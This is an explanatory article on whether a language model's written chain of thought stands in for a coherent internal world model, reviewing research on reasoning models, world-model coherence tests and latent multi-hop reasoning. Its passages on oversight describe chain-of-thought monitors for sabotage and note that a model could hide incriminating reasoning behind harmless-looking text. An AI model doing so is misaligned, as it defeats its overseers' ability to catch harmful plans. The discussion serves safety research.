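# Written chain-of-thought reasoning as a substitute for a coherent internal world model

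## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Since 2024, the strongest models have written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. One hypothesis is that this writing helps because it makes up for the lack of a consistent picture of the world. On this view, a model has absorbed a great many facts without fitting them into one such picture, and it connects them into inferences and plans by writing out its reasoning. The hypothesis interests AI safety researchers because people can read text but can interpret very little of what happens inside a network. If a model had to write out its reasoning to form a dangerous plan, an overseer could notice the plan while the model was still forming it.

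*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a small example. Suppose someone asks a model that learned from Wikipedia for the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page seldom describes its capital's climate. So the model may know that the capital is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate, but still get the combined question wrong. Here "know" means only that the model answers correctly when asked for that one fact. It would probably do better if it first wrote that the capital of France is Paris. Prystawski and colleagues grant that the model might get the answer right without the extra step, and a current model very likely would for a city as famous as Paris. The example illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

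### Tokens, forward passes and activations

How these networks run explains why writing a word down matters to a machine. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes for readers without a technical background. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the final layer, the network turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token.

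One run of the network, from the input to the next token, is called a forward pass. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer in one pass cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave this as a reason why models of the time could write a short program but often could not predict its output. They let the model write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, then the answer, 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models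 without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with it did better the larger they were.

The scratchpad lets information travel from the top of the network back to the bottom. Within a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Later passes can use the activations computed for earlier tokens, but only in higher layers than the ones that produced them: the fortieth layer can use what the thirty-ninth computed several tokens ago, but the fifth cannot. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes, that the written token is the one exception. Lower layers cannot use a result that emerges near the top unless the model writes it down. The written result then enters the next pass at the bottom, like any other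 word of the input, and every layer can work on it.

In the Paris case, a model that answers at once has to retrieve "Paris" and then use it to retrieve "oceanic" in a single pass through its layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes how this can fail. If the network stores the capital of France in its twentieth layer and the climate of Paris in its tenth, it has already passed the second fact by the time it retrieves the first. Writing "Paris" starts a new pass from the first layer. This explanation is probably incomplete, because when Balesni and colleagues forced one small model to store invented facts in the right order of layers, it still could not combine them without writing.

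Unlike activations, text is made of tokens from a finite list, so a slightly wrong number inside the network gets rounded to a definite word or digit before the next step begins. Nye and colleagues expected this to keep small errors from building up over a long calculation. They also noted that a model that writes intermediate results in the text doesn't have to hold them all in its activations. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes scratchpads similarly, as a working memory that later steps reuse, but adds that these records grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably when they get long.

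### From prompting to reasoning models

Scratchpads needed special training or examples in a rigid format. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect with ordinary English and gave it the name now in common use. A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before it answers or acts. They put a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9.

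The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another, and scored worse than they did without them. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. But in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that the most capable models he tested do improve when filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, follows the question. For those models, some of the benefit of extra tokens evidently does not depend on what the tokens are.

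*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that written reasoning can help a model even without worked examples. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of one GPT-3 model from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The same sentence brought no real gain on two sets of commonsense questions, one of which requires the model to work out which facts to combine. Kojima and colleagues thought a larger model might benefit there, and Wei's group had seen an improvement on the fact-combining set with Google's largest model. Still, the early evidence that written reasoning helps with calculation was much stronger than the evidence that it helps models combine knowledge, and the claim at issue here is mostly about knowledge.

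In 2024 developers began training models to produce better chains of thought, which had until then been a prompting technique. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model whose chain of thought the company had improved by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI has since retired the first version of o1, but the training method has spread, and *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) calls it standard practice.

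OpenAI published few details of its training, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives many. For its experimental model R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded them for giving a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between two markers. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning said. During training, accuracy on the same mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the responses grew much longer. They also became hard to read in places, with English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

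This history matters to the claim because the two kinds of text are produced in different ways. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply, so they are shaped by training that rewards replies for looking helpful and harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a reasoning model's training as, in effect, a search for whatever chain of thought best leads to a high-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues compare such text to activations, which developers also shape only through the results they lead to. This makes it more plausible that the model's computation depends on the text. It does not show that the text is a true account of the computation, a property researchers call faithfulness, and R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese suggests that readability can decline when training doesn't reward it.

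### World models and coherence

The claim is that written chain-of-thought reasoning substitutes for a coherent internal world model. A world model is a representation of a domain's states and how they change, good enough to predict and plan with. A mental street map of a city is one example. A world model is coherent if the language model's judgements agree with one consistent state of affairs, however a question is worded.

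A model can fall short of coherence in two ways. It might affirm that France's capital is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate, but also affirm that France's capital has a desert climate. These three statements can't all be true, so the model contradicts itself. Or it might affirm the first two statements but have no answer when asked about the climate of France's capital. The Paris example illustrates this second failure, a gap. Writing "Paris" can plausibly close a gap. Whether writing also removes contradictions is a separate question, because a model can write a false step as easily as a true one.

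Good performance does not show that a system has a coherent world model, though formal tests can check for one. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that a network could direct a driver through New York City almost without error, even though its internal map of the streets was wrong. By contrast, the essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* grants that language models contain many implicit models of particular subjects, some of them equivalent for practical purposes to the ones people use. It counts applying the right one at the right time as part of coherence. If that is right, language models lack a way to retrieve the relevant knowledge when it is needed more than they lack the knowledge itself, and writing a sentence that names Paris is one way to retrieve it.

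### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that models reason in text has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that writing helps a model combine knowledge it holds in separate pieces. The strong form is that a model's coherent plans exist only in the text it writes, and never in its activations alone.

The strong form cannot be true of every inference, because models can do some multi-step reasoning in their activations without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. Greenblatt asked models questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and allowed no written reasoning. With filler after the question, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that chain two facts and 34% of those that chain three. On questions that chain four, every model he tested was at or near chance. So a defender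 of the strong form has to say how long or difficult a plan must be before written reasoning becomes necessary. The answer depends on no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues defend a position close to this restricted version. Their "externalized reasoning property" holds that when a task is difficult enough, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The transformer needs this memory because its architecture can't fit a long enough series of dependent steps into one forward pass. People can usually understand the text because models learn from human language and tend to keep using words as people do. Neither claim implies the full strong form. A model might write down some of a plan's intermediate results but keep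 the plan's purpose in its activations, and Korbak and colleagues say that the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden.

Which form holds matters a great deal for oversight. A company might use a model as a programmer and have a second program, a monitor, read its chain of thought for signs of sabotage. Under the weak form, the monitor will catch some sabotage, because models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity rather than a necessity, and warn that it is not robust. A clean record is then little evidence of innocence, since the model may have planned sabotage without writing about it. Under the strong form, a clean record would be real evidence of innocence, provided the monitor can understand what it reads, because the model could not have planned sabotage without writing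 the plan down.

Some proposals need the second kind of assurance. A safety case, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare, is a structured argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe in a given setting. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a safety case that relies on reading the chain of thought would need evidence that a model cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone. The weak form cannot supply that evidence. The restricted strong form would not be enough by itself either, because it is still unknown whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

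The claim supports a workable method of oversight only if five premises hold: a model's internal knowledge is fragmented, text joins the fragments, hard planning needs the text, the text shows what the model is doing, and all of this will remain true as developers change how they build and train their models. The first two concern how models handle knowledge, and both could be true of a model that hides its plans. The other three determine whether anyone can rely on reading the text. The last depends partly on developers, who could adopt designs that reason at length in activations without writing anything down.

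## What makes a world model coherent, and how to test for it

Testing whether a model's internal knowledge is fragmented is hard while the term "world model" stays vague. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using worlds whose rules are fully known, such as a street map or a board game. Researchers can then write down what a coherent model would do and count how often a network does something else. The network mentioned above, which gave good driving directions without an accurate map of New York, comes from this study.

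### States and continuations

The definition covers any world that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that determines which tokens are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. For example, the states could be positions in a board game and the tokens moves, or the states could be intersections in a city and the tokens turns.

Suppose a sequence of tokens *s* leads to a state *q*. Let V(*q*) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal from *q*, and let M(*s*) be the set of all continuations that the network allows after *s*. The network has exactly recovered the world if M(*s*) = V(*q*) for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that reaches it. So the network must allow the same continuations after any two sequences that reach the same state. If the sequences reach different states, the allowed continuations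 must differ exactly where the legal ones do. Because networks give every token a nonzero probability, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if the network gave each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

Suppose a driver starts at the south-west intersection of a grid with four north–south streets and four east–west streets, and moves one block at a time. Going north and then east leads to the same intersection as going east and then north, so a coherent network must allow exactly the same onward routes in both cases. If it allows "north, north" after the first route but not after the second, no map of the grid fits its predictions, because the same stretch of road would have to be both open and closed to the driver.

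Now suppose the driver goes north, north and then east, and ends up one block further north. All four turns are legal at both this corner and the earlier one, so testing only the next turn can't show whether the network distinguishes them. Testing two turns can, because "north, north" leads to the district's northern edge from the first corner but off the map from the second.

A theorem from the 1950s, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, guarantees that a continuation of this kind always exists. Two sequences are equivalent if no continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. A finite automaton can describe a world if and only if there are finitely many of these equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. Any two of its states therefore have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that continuation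 may be long. The theorem does not cover how a machine stores its states. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), which also draws on the theorem, notes that an automaton represents its classes explicitly, while a language model might do the equivalent with states spread across its activations.

The length of the separating continuation matters because researchers had usually tested networks one token at a time, checking whether the most probable next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the world if it allows exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence. But a network can come very close to that standard without having learned anything about the world. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no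 record of the game plays a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it can go wrong only once a column has filled up.

They built two metrics from the theorem. For the compression metric, they pick a state and two different sequences that reach it. The pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both sequences, and 0 if they find a continuation that it allows after only one. For the distinction metric, they pick two different states and compare the continuations that actually separate them with those the network treats as separating them. Recall is the share of the actual separating continuations that the network treats as separating, and precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are real.

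Both metrics are needed. The random disc-dropping program would score perfectly on compression, since it always allows everything, but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every history as a separate case could do well on distinction and fail on compression.

### Taxi routes

For the driving test, Vafa and colleagues turned routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections into text. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next item. They trained one only on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014, another on shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks through the streets.

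All three networks did very well on the usual diagnostics. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for journeys outside its training data. Scores on the new metrics were much lower, except for the distinction scores of the network trained on random walks. Even that network failed the compression test for half of the states. The table's probe column gives the accuracy of a second, simple model trained to read the driver's current corner from the network's activations.

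| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds corner | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows why incoherence matters in practice. At each turn, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a valid route to the destination. A driver with a map could have found that route. For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

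Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they corrupted routes from the true map at the network's error rate. The map they drew from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one.

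The networks trained on shortest routes may have failed partly because of their data. They never saw a legal but wasteful turn, and the test used random histories unlike anything in their training. A driver with a map could handle those histories, so this is still a real failure, but it doesn't show what a network could learn from more varied routes. The network trained on random walks is better evidence of that. Its results were mixed, though it distinguished different states almost perfectly, and 74% of its routes were still valid when three turns in four were detours.

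Its compression score also depends heavily on the cut-off. Counting any token with a probability above 0.01% as allowed raised compression to 0.79 and left distinction recall at 0.97. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but reduced recall to 0.11. No reported setting gives a perfect score on both. The metric is also strict, because one mismatch among 30 sampled routes fails a pair. This network probably had a good but flawed map, whereas those trained on shortest routes had little that could be called a map.

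### Othello and what a probe can show

The best-known evidence that networks form world models comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a network trained on such records never sees the board. Li and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on these records. According to Vafa and colleagues, the networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could recover the state of the board from their activations, so the networks had apparently learned something about the position from the moves alone.

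Vafa and colleagues applied their metrics to two of these networks, and only the one trained on synthetic games passed. It scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, and it kept playing almost perfectly when random legal moves replaced half of its own. So transformers can acquire a coherent model of a fairly complicated world just by predicting the next token. The other network, trained on championship games, had done about as well on the older diagnostics. But it scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when random moves replaced a tenth of its choices.

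Championship games and shortest taxi routes cover only the small share of possible states that people had reason to reach. Random games and random walks reach many more states by many more paths, and in both domains the networks trained on them were more coherent. It's unclear whether language models are more like the networks trained on purposeful data or those trained on random data. People write text for particular purposes, as they play tournament games, but they also describe the same facts in many different ways.

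A probe can find the right corner 91% of the time in a network that scores 0.10 on compression, because a probe can detect information in the activations whether or not the network uses it. In the grid example, suppose the activations hold both the driver's corner and the last turn taken. A probe will find the corner after either route. But if the later layers rely on the last turn to choose the next one, the network will still continue differently after "north, east" than after "east, north". A probe also examines one moment at a time, whereas coherence concerns whole continuations, in which small errors can add up.

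The result of a probe can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Nanda and colleagues that probes of Othello networks gave different results when the researchers inverted the standard description of the board according to whose turn it was. A probe's failure is therefore ambiguous too, since the network may represent the right state in a form that the researcher did not look for.

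A network may also hold only part of the state. Vafa and colleagues took Othello networks that could already predict moves and trained them further to output the full board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones allowed the same next moves as the true boards. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Such a network can pass a test on the next move, and a probe could score well on most squares, even if the network doesn't represent the full position.

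### Planetary orbits

In the same 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the paths of planets had learned Newton's laws, by checking whether it used them when it learned a new task. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, and his laws also applied to many other problems. A network might therefore predict orbits as Kepler did without having learned Newton's laws.

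Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals and trained a transformer on these sequences. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on many small datasets, each for predicting a quantity that depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the transformer had organized its knowledge around those masses, positions and velocities, it should give similar answers for similar physical states when it extrapolates from a few examples. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

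The model's predictions of gravitational force were even worse. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on true values of the force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one body's mass and not on distance. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

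*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to this study, traced the failure partly to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the network's internal map of these positions was still badly distorted after training. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

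Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates with added noise, and varied how many past positions the network could use. A probe could read the parameters of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly when the network used 100 past positions, and could instead read the force almost perfectly when it used only two. The networks that used 100 positions made better predictions. On this account, a transformer can lack Newton's model because it has learned Kepler's, which is adequate for predicting orbits.

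This exposes a limit of the method, because researchers have to name a world model before they can test for it, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, and a network that fails the test may have a different one. But the evidence that networks learned Kepler's model comes from probes, in a simplified version of the original set-up. Probes show what researchers can read from the activations, but not whether the network would use it in a new task. A probe for force scored about 0.9 out of 1 even on the networks that supposedly followed Kepler, so a fairly high score is weak evidence of which model a network relies on.

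In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Othello networks on small datasets in which each board had a random label, then checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board received the same answer. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on this test, and an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71. But when the networks were fine-tuned to say whether black or white had more discs, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one only 75%. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the network something useful about the board, even though it did not use the board as its basis for generalizing.

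### From small networks to large language models

Nearly all of these results come from networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on a single domain, and some of the incoherence may be specific to how researchers trained them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through artificial street networks. They measured how similar the activations were when two different routes led to the same next position and had the same goal, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.22 for transformers trained to predict one token at a time and 0.32 for those trained to predict the next four. But predicting several tokens can also teach a transformer shortcuts between places that no street connects, because it makes activations more similar for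 any histories that lead to the same future tokens.

Vafa and colleagues tested large language models in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible given the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement that is valid after one is also valid after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Compression scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

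These scores make the models look more inconsistent than they were, because a model failed a case if its verdicts differed on any one of five further statements. If those disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score would mean that its two verdicts on a given statement matched about 73% of the time, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model could solve complete puzzles perfectly while judging incomplete ones inconsistently.

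Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the difficulty probably lay in recognizing that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a person might also fail to guess what an unlabelled column of numbers means.

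More recent work on language models mostly measures how well they predict the next state of a world, rather than whether their world models are coherent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, concludes that models that rely on prompting alone are unreliable simulators and that fine-tuned ones do much better. It also reports that errors compound, so accuracy on single steps does not guarantee consistency over many, a pattern similar to the one in the taxi study. In one test the survey covers, leading models performed close to chance when reasoning several steps ahead about a physical environment, while people remained highly accurate.

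*Grid-Bench* (2026) applies a long version of this kind of test to current models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reads the rules of a grid world of about 250 cells and a history of up to 64 events, then must give the final state of the whole grid. It can use up to 128,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. With that much room to write, a model could score well by tracking the state in its written reasoning, so a good score would not show that it tracks the state in its activations.

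In both the seating puzzles and the orbit test, the models could write out their reasoning before answering, so the results measure the model and its text together. Whether that text is coherent is a separate question. The taxi and Othello networks output only the next turn or move, which makes them cleaner evidence about internal world models but weaker evidence about systems trained on a large share of everything people have written.

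A language model also deals with many domains rather than a single world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes the idea of a local world model, which explains a system's behaviour in one domain but may be irrelevant to its behaviour elsewhere. The paper speculates that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, a language model could have a coherent model of an Othello board and an incoherent one of Manhattan, and researchers would have to test each domain separately.

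## Facts that models know but do not join

Researchers can't list the states of everything a language model has read about, so they can't test its knowledge the way they tested the map of Manhattan. They can test small pieces of it by checking that the model answers two questions correctly, then asking a third that can be answered by combining those two facts. They require an immediate answer so that the model can't reason in writing first. In the simplest test of this kind, researchers use only one fact and ask about it in both directions.

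### One fact, two directions

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that this was common. GPT-4 identified a parent 79% of the time when asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. When given those parents and asked for their child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

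That comparison is loose, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had learned from, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out information about individuals. So Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts whose word order they controlled, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, each in 30 paraphrases, and another thirty always with the description first.

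When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly 50.0% of the time for facts with the name first and 96.7% for facts with the description first. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set. A much larger training set didn't help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

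Next-token training explains much of this. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training raises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given those before it. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" therefore trains the probability of the film given the director. Only sentences in the other order directly train the probability of the director given the film. As a sketch of an explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the first kind of sentence adds information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but does not reward adding information about Barrington to its representation of the film.

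*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports the view that next-token training contributes to the reversal curse, a model's failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, scored 0%. The models differ in other ways too, but a new fine-tuning method also raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

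According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order. Training on every text a second time, with the words reversed but the names left intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

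Written reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty either. GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt, so it could have answered the Pfeiffer question by first writing that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But to begin that sentence, it would have needed the name it couldn't recall. With enough room to write, a model might list famous actors and recall each one's mother in turn. That could work when the child is a film star, but probably not when the child could be almost anyone.

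### Two facts and a bridge

Most research on joining facts uses two-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula. The question never names Stevie Wonder, who connects the two facts. Researchers call him the bridge entity.

As with Paris and its climate, a network that answers in one forward pass has to identify the bridge early enough for later layers to use it. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on these mechanisms by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues that found language models identifying the bridge first and using it in later layers. Many failures came from identifying the bridge too late. Biran and colleagues could correct some of them by back-patching, or copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the network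 again. This can make the bridge available to the layers that need it, much as writing its name does.

However, a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the intermediate fact. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly guess the United States just because she is American. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

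Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, therefore looked for the bridge inside the network. They gave three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 kinds of question. To test whether the model identified the singer, they checked whether its activations at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder's name than those at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". To test whether the model used the singer, they adjusted the activations to strengthen that signal. If the model relied on the signal, its answer should have moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly for Stevie Wonder's mother.

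The signal for the bridge rose in about 70% of cases, and strengthening it had the expected effect in about 60%, compared with 50% by chance for each. Both happened in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated steps would produce a similar figure, since 70% of 60% is 42%. Results varied widely by kind of question, and for up to 23% of the kinds, evidence for both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were clearly better at identifying the bridge but not at using it. Yang and colleagues expected the real process to be spread over more layers and tokens than they examined, so their figures may understate what the models could do.

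### Facts learned apart

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of shortcuts by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 made-up trios, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training data included a question like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and its answer, so the models could learn to join such facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

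All four models learned the separate facts, and with written reasoning they did well on questions that combined them about the 243 trios. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure this, training gave the correct city no advantage over a city from another trio. Neither storing the facts in the right order of layers nor training the network to represent the bridge partway through helped.

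Llama 3 8B did answer some combined questions when both facts about a trio appeared in the same training document. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts alongside those of ten other trios. In the shared-document case, the model may not have joined the facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if Russ, Hay and Showing appear in that order in one document, next-token training can link Russ to Showing directly.

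Their last experiment gives better evidence that a model can join facts without writing out its reasoning. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people and relied on what it already knew for the rest. For example, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. It could not have seen the answers to such questions before. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without writing, which suggests that it can join facts in its activations but usually doesn't. It would have scored about 64% if it had joined every pair of facts it knew.

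### Where the join breaks

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the bridge has to play two roles. A model trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as the input to a second lookup, and the network may represent Hay differently in each role.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested this idea by changing facts that models already had. After fine-tuning, a model might correctly state that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, but name the leader of her old country when asked for her country's head of state. The model then contradicts itself as well as failing to connect the facts. On 213 questions of this kind, three models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with their original facts.

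Shi then replaced the model's activations at the end of the phrase that stood for the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of", with those the original model produces when it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, doing this in a middle layer raised accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could still look up a head of state, but fine-tuning had trained it to output "Japan" without changing how its middle layers represented the woman's country.

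Models can also fail to join facts because the lookup fails. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new combined questions if their second fact had already served as the second step of a training question. If it had only seen that fact alone, it stayed near chance however long it trained.

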